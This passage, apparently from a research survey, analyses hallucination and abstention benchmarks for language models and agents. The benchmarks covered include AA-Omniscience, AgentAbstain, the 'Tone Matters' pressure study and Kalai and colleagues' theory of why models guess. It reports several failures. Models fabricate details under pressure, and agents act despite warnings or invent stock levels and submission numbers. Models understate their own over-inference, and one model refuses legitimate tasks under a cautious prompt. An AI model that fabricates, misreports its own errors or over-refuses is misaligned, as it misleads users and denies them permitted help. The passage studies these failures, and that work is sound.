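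The pairing of questions makes the drop in accuracy easy to test. In 469 cases a model answered both versions of a question. Of these, 97 went from correct to wrong when the detail was missing, and 20 went from wrong to correct. If the missing detail made no difference, changes in the two directions should be about equally common. The usual test (McNemar's) divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

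z = (97 − 20) / √(97 + 20) ≈ 7.1

A value beyond about 2 would be unlikely to arise by chance, so 7.1 leaves little doubt.

If the incomplete versions are counted as unanswerable questions, d′ is about 1.7 and c is about 1.3. The models' sensitivity was close to that of the invented models A and B, but their criterion was further towards answering than either's. These estimates are rough because 9 of the 12 abstentions on complete questions were on items that referred to answer options missing from the prompt. Some incomplete versions also still pointed strongly to one answer, so answering them was reasonable.

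#### The hypotheses

The researchers registered four hypotheses before scoring any responses.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors on incomplete specialist questions exceed errors on complete general ones by at least 15 points | Held: 67.2% against 28.9% of attempts |
| Wrong answers still sound sure | Held: 75.3% carried no hedge |
| Specialist questions fail at least 10 points more often than general ones in every model | Held: gaps of 21.0 to 25.1 points |
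| Behaviour depends on the stated identity of the user | Held only in part |

The study's other figures help separate the effects of subject and missing detail in the first comparison. Specialist questions had an error rate 23.4 points higher than general ones across both versions, and removing the detail added 12.9 points across both subjects. The subject therefore seems to account for more of the 38-point gap than the missing detail does. But even the effect of subject is uncertain, because more than half of the specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit common misconceptions, while most of the general ones were ordinary trivia.

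The second hypothesis concerns how firmly models word their claims. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so hedging only weakly distinguished the two (AUROC 0.56). Most of the unhedged errors were plain statements, and only 2.1% of all wrong answers used words like "definitely". Models also rarely said what they assumed an incomplete question meant. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers named an assumed subject or mentioned the missing context.

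Two people graded the responses and agreed well on correctness (kappa 0.85), but both had marked requests for clarification as wrong answers. An audit reclassified 247 replies as abstentions, 238 of them on incomplete questions. Without the audit, the measured share of wrong answers on those questions could have been as high as 68% instead of 34.5%, and the models would have seemed never to detect missing information.

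#### Who is asking

To test the effect of the user's identity, the researchers asked 50 medical questions with no introduction or with a sentence introducing the user as a patient, a physician or a pharmacology researcher. Answers averaged 188 words with no introduction, 259 for the patient and 268 for each expert. Stating any identity had about the same effect, although the researchers had expected a difference between patients and experts.

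Another 50 questions dealt with safety, such as why nobody should mix bleach and ammonia. The researchers predicted that models would give experts fewer warnings. Warnings appeared in 90.8% of answers when the user gave no introduction, 94.4% when the user was introduced as a physician and 89.6% when introduced as a researcher. Neither expert's rate differed reliably from the rate with no introduction. Users introduced as patients got a warning in 99.2% of answers, perhaps because the introduction mentioned a new prescription. Only the part of the fourth hypothesis about pronouns held. When models filled a blank in a sentence about a worker, they chose "she" 117 times and "he" once for nurses, and "he" 73 times and "she" once for engineers. That test varied the occupation in the sentence, not the user's identity.

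Nobody graded the medical answers for accuracy, so the study doesn't show that a stated identity makes models hallucinate more. It does suggest that a stated identity could lead to more errors by making answers longer. In the earlier example of 20 independent claims with a 5% error rate, making the answer 45% longer, with proportionally more claims, would raise the chance of at least one error from 64% to about 77%, even though the model is no more likely to guess.

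### Pressure to answer

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how pressure affects models that read images. They generated 600 images in which the crucial detail is missing or illegible, such as a name badge with blurred text or a clock without hands. They then put five prompts about each image to three small open-weight models (MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B).

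| Level | Prompt for the badge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Is the name clearly visible? Answer yes or no |
| 2 | Please attempt to transcribe the name |
| 3 | Accurately transcribe the name |
| 4 | You are required to transcribe the name |
| 5 | Provide the name immediately, without refusing or explaining |

People judged whether each response made up a specific detail, to measure how often models fabricate. GPT-4o-mini scored severity without seeing the image, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for an elaborate invention. A hedged or partial guess scores 3 and a confident, specific one scores 4, so the severity score partly reflects how firmly a model asserts something.

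Frequency and severity both rose sharply from level 1 to level 2, but neither rose steadily after that. For Qwen2-VL, severity fell from level 2 to level 3, and frequency fell from level 3 to level 4. For MiniCPM-V, both fell at level 5, the strongest pressure, where it refused more often. The two Qwen models' severity scores stayed high at level 5, so only one of the three models clearly responded to the strongest pressure by refusing.

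One published example shows why the two measures are worth separating. A model replied "No" when asked whether the time on a watch was visible, then gave the time as 3:13 at all the other levels. At level 2 it mentioned distortion and glare and said the watch "seems to read approximately 3:13", but at level 5 it stated the time without qualification.

Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile wording triggers the models' safety training and so produces refusals. Their prompts don't test this well, because level 5 is demanding but not abusive, and it differs from level 4 in forbidding refusal as well as in tone. In the published examples for clocks, level 5 also asks for the name on the clock instead of the time. Some refusals may also be misleading. In one example, the model declined to disclose the name on a badge because of privacy and security, which implies that it could read the name.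 Under the human graders' rules, such a refusal counts as free of hallucination.

The jump from level 1 to level 2 is hard to interpret because the task changes from judging visibility to transcribing. Correct answers at level 1 also don't establish that the models knew the detail was missing when they made it up at level 2. All of the images lacked the detail, so a model that always said "No" would be right every time. Including images with legible badges and clocks would show whether the models could tell legible details from missing ones.

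*MASK*, a benchmark Scale Labs made with the Center for AI Safety, first establishes what a model takes to be true, for example about the US poverty rate in 2020, and then tests whether the model contradicts this under pressure. It measures lying rather than answering without evidence, but the same two steps would work for hallucination. A tester could ask neutrally what a badge shows, then ask again under pressure, and count only the cases in which the model first admits it doesn't know and then gives a name.

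### Permission to abstain

Several experiments described earlier show that a sentence in the prompt can greatly change how often models abstain. On SyntHal, for example, one such instruction stopped two models from fabricating at all. But that benchmark contains only questions about invented subjects, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers the instruction would prevent.

A useful summary is the number of correct answers lost for each wrong answer avoided. It can be calculated from two of the earlier experiments and compared with the number expected if the model abstained at random.

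| Experiment | Correct lost per wrong avoided | If abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt instead of being told to guess | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, abstention option added to multiple-choice questions | 1.47 | 1.75 |

GPT-5-mini gave up one correct answer for about every ten wrong ones it avoided. GPT-4o gave up more correct answers than it avoided wrong ones, and chose when to abstain only slightly better than chance. Permission to abstain was therefore worthwhile for GPT-5-mini, but for GPT-4o only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth losing more than about one and a half correct ones. The two results come from different test formats, so they don't establish which model is better at choosing when to abstain.

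Testers should also try each instruction in several wordings, since Gemma 3 followed a stated threshold in one wording but not in another. To learn whether system prompts have more effect than user messages, they should test the same sentence in both places. Comparing a cautious system prompt with a differently worded user message would mix the effects of wording and placement.

### Answer length and language

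Models in Fan and colleagues' study abstained much more often on short questions than in long answers with citations. This suggests that asking for a long answer encourages models to invent facts, but the two tests also used different questions and instructions. A direct test would ask a model the same questions each time and request a sentence, a paragraph or a page. The grader should score the requested fact separately from everything the model adds. Otherwise, a longer answer could score worse only because it includes harder facts, or better because it includes easy ones.

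To test whether the language of the question affects hallucination, the tester needs translations with the same meaning and reference answers that include local spellings of names. People should check the grader separately in each language, because a grader that rejects correct answers more often in Swahili than in English would create a false difference in hallucination. A model may also know a fact in one language and fail to recall it in another. If the model is told to guess when unsure and is still less accurate in one language, at least part of the difference comes from what it can recall in that language.

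*Wrong with Confidence* used only English, but HalluHard compared programming languages, which is a rough parallel to comparing human languages. Python produced the fewest hallucinations in 15 of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. GPT-5-nano hallucinated in 56.7% of its responses about Python and 84.7% of those about Elixir, a much less common language. Fan and colleagues take this as further evidence that models hallucinate more where their knowledge is thin. The requests for different languages weren't translations of each other, so they may also have differed in difficulty.

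### Evidence or threshold?

Web search changes a model's evidence by adding sources, and omitting the subject of a question does so by removing information needed to answer it. A model with a fixed threshold should abstain more often when it has less information, as the five models did. Their attempted answers could also become less accurate at the same threshold, because they would be only moderately confident on more of the questions. Neither study shows whether the threshold also changed.

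An instruction to guess most clearly changes only the model's threshold for answering, since it gives no facts about the question. Stating a confidence threshold or allowing the model to abstain works the same way, but a warning that some questions have no answer also gives the model information about the test.

The remaining results could come from either source, or from both. Each needs a different extra test.

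| Condition | Why the result is ambiguous | Test that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Later turns | Earlier errors remain in view, and the questions change | Ask the last question again with the earlier errors corrected, and again on its own |
| More reasoning | It may improve recall or make the model more cautious | Compare accuracy under an instruction to guess, with and without reasoning |
| Niche instead of invented subjects | The model may know some of the niche facts | Use only niche facts that it has failed to recall in many attempts |
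| Pressure | A fall in fabrication may reflect general refusal | Add legible images and count the correct answers lost |
| Stated identity | The study measured length and warnings, not accuracy | Grade the same factual questions under each identity |
| Longer answers | More claims allow more errors at the same threshold | Grade the requested fact separately from the additions |

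## Comparing models

A fair comparison uses the same questions, prompt and grader for every model. AA-Omniscience, the test of specialist facts described earlier, does this. Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026 with results for 86 models.

### The latest AA-Omniscience results

Artificial Analysis lists the top three results on each measure. On 1 November 2026, five models held those places. The words in brackets are effort settings.

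| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59%* | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 54–66%* | 14–53%* | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% or less* | 4% | 46 or less* |
| Command A+ | 53% or less* | 14% | 46 or less* |

The starred figures are calculated from the others. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so Fable 5.1 got 68 − 46 = 22% of the questions wrong, which is 69% of the 32% it didn't answer correctly. The ranges and upper limits are inferred from a model's absence from one of the top-three lists. All of these are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

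Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score because it answers at least ten more questions per hundred correctly than Argon. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68 right but has a lower net score because it gets 22 wrong.

With 3,000 questions, the margin of error on the net score is about 2 points for Carbon and 3 for Fable 5.1. Carbon's 6-point lead over Opus 5.5 is too large for the choice of questions to explain, but the 2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could be due to chance.

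The two Claude results also have the label "Default Fallback". An entry for the older Claude Fable 5 on Jackson and colleagues' original leaderboard lists Opus 4.8 as its fallback, so a second model presumably answers some of the questions. If so, the scores measure the combination of models that a customer gets rather than the named model alone.

### Why version 1 and version 1.1 can't be compared

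Half of the difference is in the questions. Artificial Analysis cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

Removing easy questions affects the three scores differently. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20. If the tester drops 30 of the questions the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 43% and its net score from 40 to 14. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that rate excludes correct answers. Adding new questions can raise or lower each of the three scores.

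The grader has also changed: Jackson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and version 1.1 uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) moved a group of its grading checks to a newer model in August and reported that most models' scores on its Intelligence Index shifted by less than a point. But the index averages several tests, so a small change in it could hide a larger one in the hallucination rate.

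No fixed correction can convert scores between the two versions, because most models scored lower on version 1.1 but Fable 5.1 rose from 43 to 46. In early September, Fable 5.1 was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 1, but on version 1.1 it is in the top three and Astra isn't. A one-point gap could reverse by chance, but the example shows why a model's rank on one version shouldn't be used to infer its rank on the other.

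### Knowledge and restraint

The November 2025 results are still useful as history because they compare models of that time on the same questions. The table combines Jackson and colleagues' figures for three models with a slightly later result for Gemini 3 Pro from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
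|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 54% | 88% | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |

GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Haiku, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers (about 49 per 100 questions, against 22). Opus answered nearly as many correctly as GPT-5 but got only about 31 per 100 wrong. Greater knowledge did not make these models less likely to guess.

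Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models, too, tended to be more accurate but didn't always have better net scores. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

Different models continued to lead on the two measures through 2026. In the spring, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate at 17%, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. In September, Fable 5.1 was the most accurate at 67%, while MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%. Hardly any of MiniCPM5-1B's failures were wrong answers, so it must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. It could probably answer few questions correctly, which would make its low rate of limited use.

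The latest results again show that a model can know more than another and still be more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Fable 5.1 is at least 20 points more accurate than Argon, but its hallucination rate is about 69%, compared with 4% for Argon. Greater knowledge alone is unlikely to explain this gap, even though it can raise a model's rate at the same answering threshold, as shown earlier, because Argon got only 2% to 4% of all the questions wrong, compared with 22% for Fable 5.1.

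A single model can now achieve both high accuracy and a low hallucination rate. Carbon has an accuracy of about 59% and a hallucination rate of about 11%, whereas none of the four models in the 2025 table combined accuracy above 50% with a hallucination rate below 50%.

A company's reputation for caution can also go out of date within a year. In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Google's had some of the highest, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports rates of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 91% for Gemini 3 Flash. A year later, Google had the two lowest rates. The figures come from different versions of the test, but the order of models within each version is valid.

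### Whether an agent should act

AI agents carry out tasks with software tools, so going ahead without enough information can do more damage than a wrong answer. *AgentAbstain* tests whether agents stop when they should. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as email accounts, file systems and travel bookings. Each pair consists of a task that an agent can safely complete and a version with a single change that means the agent should not complete it.

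In one pair, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass email for a specific booking number and save the attached ticket. The altered version leaves out the number, and the inbox contains several boarding passes, so the agent should ask which one the user means. In the altered versions from other pairs, the instructions contradict each other, a necessary tool is missing or broken, two records conflict, or the agent comes across a warning partway through.

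The researchers ran each of 17 models once on every task. GPT-5.4 classified each final response by whether the agent had abstained, and its labels matched the majority label from three people on 196 of 200 responses. A higher *c* here means a stronger tendency to act.

| Group | Model | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
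| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 1.21 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| Open-weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 |
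| Open-weight | GLM-5 | 1.44 | 0.35 |
| Open-weight | GPT-OSS 120B | 1.33 | 0.36 |
| Open-weight | Kimi K2.5 | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| Open-weight | MiniMax M2.5 | 1.28 | 0.58 |

The 95% intervals extend about 0.25 on either side of each d′ and about 0.12 on either side of each *c*. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly differ in discrimination, but many of the models between them don't clearly differ from one another. Every model had a positive *c*, though the intervals for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 include zero.

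The average *c* was 0.20 for Anthropic, 0.25 for OpenAI, 0.51 for the open-weight models and 0.70 for Google. The researchers regard this as the clearest difference between providers. But OpenAI's own models range from 0.04 to 0.54, a spread as wide as the gap between the Anthropic and Google averages, and Google's average comes from only two models. A buyer would learn more from a model's own figure than from its developer's name.

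#### Two upgrades compared

Separating d′ from *c* shows that two companies' newer models changed in different ways. The abstention rates below follow from the d′ and *c* values in the previous table.

| Model | Abstained when it should | Abstained when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 9% |

DeepSeek's newer model abstained less on both kinds of task. Its discrimination barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while its criterion rose by 0.27 (interval 0.14 to 0.41). The researchers suggest that training that rewards action would produce this pattern, but they have no direct evidence about how DeepSeek trained the model.

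GPT-5.5 was also more inclined to act than its predecessor, but its discrimination improved from 1.37 to 1.78. It cut its unnecessary abstentions by more than half and missed only slightly more of the necessary ones. The rate of missed abstentions alone would make both new models look worse than their predecessors, even though GPT-5.5 had become much better at distinguishing tasks where it should abstain from tasks where it should act.

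#### What the failures have in common

As with factual knowledge, being good at the task didn't guarantee that a model would abstain when it should. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of handling both versions of a pair correctly, at 59.5%. Opus 4.7 was almost the same at 59.4%, but it abstained more and completed fewer tasks.

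In three of the eight scenarios, the reason to stop appears only in the result of a tool call. In 74% of the failures in those scenarios, the agent went ahead after receiving that result. The researchers conclude that the problem is mostly one of compliance, not awareness, but an agent can receive information without recognising what it means. In one task, location records put a pedestrian in two places about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, and none of the models in the researchers' case study identified this as impossible, which looks like a failure of discrimination.

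Only some of these failures are hallucinations in the sense used here. When a task lacked the tool for checking relief supplies, Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and reported made-up stock levels and a made-up submission number. Seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other, which was a serious mistake but doesn't necessarily involve a false claim.

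#### How far the ranking depends on the set-up

The closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ran in their developers' own agent software, while all six open-weight models ran in a shared system called OpenClaw. To see how much this mattered, the researchers moved four models to different software. Opus 4.7's share of correct abstentions rose from 79.0% to 92.2%, while its share of completed tasks fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. GPT-5.5 changed by less than 3 points on each measure. (The company serving the Opus model changed as well, so the software may not explain all of the difference.)

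A system prompt could reverse the ranking. The researchers told three models to check each request before acting, and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong.

| Model | Both versions correct, usual prompt | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 58.2% |

Opus 4.7 fell from first to last of the three models because it was already cautious, and the instruction made it refuse too many legitimate tasks. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing which kinds of problem the test contains, so an ordinary user's wording might help the other two models less. Even so, a ranking of agents under one prompt may not hold for a company that uses a different prompt.

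### What models invent about users

A third kind of test gives models some evidence and measures how far they go beyond it. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 imaginary users, such as a job and a hobby. The models then performed six tasks for each user, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's apartment.

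Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four groups: restatements of the facts, inferences that took one step of common sense, claims based on stereotypes, and claims with no basis. Sun and colleagues count the last two groups as over-inference. A person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference 95% of the time (kappa 0.90).

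Rates across the 12 models ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate, at 35.4%, but it is closely related to the judge model, so the result would be worth checking with judges from other companies.

Sun and colleagues see the narrow range as consistent with a tendency that current models share. The tasks could also explain it. A model asked to describe an apartment it knows nothing about will invent details unless it refuses, and the scoring counts those details against it even though the task calls for them. The rate varied more between tasks, from 27% to 59%, than between models. Some responses are also closer to fiction than to assertion, since a user who asks for an imagined apartment may not take the description as fact. Differences in restraint would be easier to see if models could ask for more information.

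The number of claims a model makes also matters to a user. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3 Flash had similar rates, at 37.6% and 41.1%, but Flash made almost twice as many claims. Averaged over 900 responses from each model, nano made about 3.3 unsupported claims per response and Flash made about 6.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro is no longer the best model on this measure, because it made more claims, and about 5.1 per response were unsupported.

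Ranking models by their own reports of over-inference would be misleading. Each model also classified its own claims, and the models that reported the least over-inference tended to have the most according to the judge. Qwen3-8B's rate was 13.0% by its own classification and 48.7% by the judge's. The rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, with an interval from −0.90 to 0.06, so the inverse relationship is uncertain. Still, the results give no sign that self-reports can replace an outside check when comparing models.

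### Is the tendency one trait?

If readiness to hallucinate were a single trait, a model that guessed freely on one test would tend to guess freely on others. Tests of short factual questions seem to roughly agree. On SimpleQA Verified in 2025, Claude Opus 4 had a far lower hallucination rate than the two Gemini 2.5 models, and Anthropic also did best on AA-Omniscience that year.

Different kinds of test can disagree on how models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26% on AA-Omniscience, against GPT-5's 81%. On HalluHard, which scores the claims in long answers with citations, Haiku did worse than GPT-5 (79.5% against 71.8%). The reversal may partly reflect differences in knowledge, because HalluHard's figures don't separate a model that guesses more from one that knows less.

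GPT-5 is another exception. Despite its 81% on AA-Omniscience, it was almost neutral between acting and abstaining in *AgentAbstain*, with a *c* of 0.04 compared with Haiku's 0.29. Gemini 3 Flash leaned heavily towards answering or acting in both tests. The settings may also have differed between tests, since GPT-5's AA-Omniscience result came from its high-effort version.

Five models appear both in *AgentAbstain* and in the study by Sun and colleagues.

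| Model | Over-inference about users | d′ as an agent | c as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.1% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.1% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.4% | 1.32 | 0.76 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. For *n* models, where *D* is the difference between a model's ranks in the two orderings, it is

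ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The models' order from least over-inference to most nearly matches their order from highest d′ to lowest. Only Kimi and DeepSeek swap places, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. The over-inference order matches the order from lowest *c* to highest less closely, with a ρ of 0.30. The models that invented less about users therefore tended to be better at recognising when an agent should stop, but not consistently more reluctant to act.

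Five models are too few to be sure of this. The approximate 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.99 for the first correlation and −0.79 to 0.93 for the second, so we can't conclude that the two correlations differ. If the correlation with *c* were still 0.30 across 86 models, as many as were in the launch of AA-Omniscience v1.1, the interval would narrow to about 0.09 to 0.48.

However, Dong and colleagues' published correlations for 18 models, described earlier, show a similar pattern. Sensitivity mostly carried over to other benchmarks, while the criterion mostly didn't. Together, the results suggest that the ability to recognise a lack of evidence is fairly general, and that readiness to go ahead without it depends more on the situation. This ability may be little more than overall capability, since newer and stronger models tended to have a higher d′ in *AgentAbstain*.

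Vectara, a search software company, runs a leaderboard that measures how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a document. The document supplies the evidence, so a model could do well without knowing many facts or ever having to decline a question. The same model could have a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which measures how often models guess when they can't recall a fact.

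Properly testing whether the tendency to hallucinate is a single trait would require running several of these benchmarks on the same few dozen models, with the same settings, and reporting d′ and *c* for each. The benchmarks would also need repeat runs, because noise can make two rankings correlate weakly even if they measure the same trait.

### Reading a ranking for a particular use

The best model for a user depends first on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The table shows AA-Omniscience v1.1 scores per 100 questions for the two most different leading models, under several penalties for wrong answers.

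| Cost of a wrong answer, in correct answers | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 4 | 40 | −20 |

Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one. It might suit someone who checks every answer and mainly wants leads. Argon leaves many more questions unanswered than Carbon, so it could overtake Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer were at least about four times the credit for a correct one. These comparisons assume that the models behave as they did under the benchmark's prompt, but they might answer differently if the user stated the penalty.

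An overall score may use weights that don't suit the user. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of failures that weren't wrong answers. A model that refused every question would still earn the whole 5%. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model avoids guessing, and the separate figures are more useful.

The test should also resemble the work the model will do. AA-Omniscience tests models without tools, so it is most relevant to questions that a model answers from memory. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is a closer match for legal work with supplied documents. Three judges check the finished work against its sources, and a material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. *AgentAbstain* is more relevant to an agent that can delete files or send payments, and the study by Sun and colleagues is more relevant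 to an assistant that keeps a profile of its user.

Results can also vary by field. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. The score for a user's own field is more relevant to them than the overall score, but less precise. If the 3,000 questions in version 1.1 were spread evenly, the margin of error on Fable 5.1's net score would be about 7 points within one of the six fields and about 19 points within one of the 42 topics.

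Comparing figures from different sources requires checking the model name, effort setting and definition of the score, as o4-mini's two hallucination rates on SimpleQA (75% and 99%) showed.

Anyone choosing between two or three models can then test them with the prompt and tools they intend to use. For factual work, the public questions from AA-Omniscience v1.1 are a reasonable starting point. At launch, scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points. That agreement may weaken as developers train new models on data that includes the public questions, so it would be safer for users to test with their own questions, including some that have no answer.

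## Changing the tendency and checking what changed

The gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how readily their models guess. To use that control well, they need to know what causes guessing and be able to distinguish a model that has learned when to abstain from one that simply abstains more. Kalai and colleagues, who offer the most developed theory of the causes, attribute guessing partly to pretraining and partly to the tests that developers use afterwards.

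### Why pretraining produces errors

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and so learns to assign a probability to every possible text. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model will generally make some errors even if everything it learns from is true. They reason that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will also generate false birthdays.

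The proof turns a language model into a classifier:

1. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Make a test in which half the items are valid texts, sampled as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Label an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Otherwise label it "error".
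4. Let *m* be the share of items with the wrong label.

The probability that the model generates an error then satisfies

err ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it labels valid and the total probability the training distribution assigns to those same texts. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to mislabel an item. If the model labels an error valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the error's 1/(2|*E*|) share of the test. If the model labels a valid text an error, it has given that text very little probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability texts the same total probability as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for only a little of that total, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

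A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model is asked for a birthday it has never seen and assigns each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 possible errors, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the model labels them all errors. It mislabels the true date, which makes up half the test, so *m* is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73% to two decimal places.

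A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. The theorem allows this because δ would be large when the model gave all its probability to a reply that rarely follows such a question in the training text. Pretraining tends to push δ towards zero, because if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI cites GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

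#### Facts that appear once

For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, which they call the singleton rate (*sr*). The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20% of the birds you have recorded belong to species you have seen only once, there is roughly a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species you haven't seen at all. In the same way, many one-off facts in the training data are a sign of many more that the data leaves out. With *N* training examples, the bound is

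err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

and it holds with at least 99% probability.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% figure is accurate only with a lot of data. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum of about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion. The formula also assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training data mentions them.

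Kalai and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that largely support the link between singletons and hallucination. Invented references fit this pattern less well. Published papers usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for making up citations. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would. They explain letter-counting errors similarly. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 across ten trials, probably because it processes text in chunks rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

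These explanations are plausible, but having several makes the theory hard to refute. If a model hallucinates about facts with a low singleton rate, one can always attribute the errors to the model's limitations rather than to a flaw in the theory. A stronger test would predict the model's error rate from both the singleton rate and how well the model can recognise true statements of that kind.

### Why guessing survives later training

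Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks undermine this effort, because a score based only on accuracy always favours guessing over abstaining. They examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine, including the software test SWE-bench, gave no credit for abstaining, and the other, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

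To show the effect, they applied a simple safeguard to four models on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The wrong-answer counts in this table are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by about one.

| Model | Correct / wrong per 100, without the check | With the check | Correct lost per wrong avoided |
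|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 0.30 |

Most users would probably welcome this trade-off, since GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and lost only 7 correct ones. But every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave the check out.

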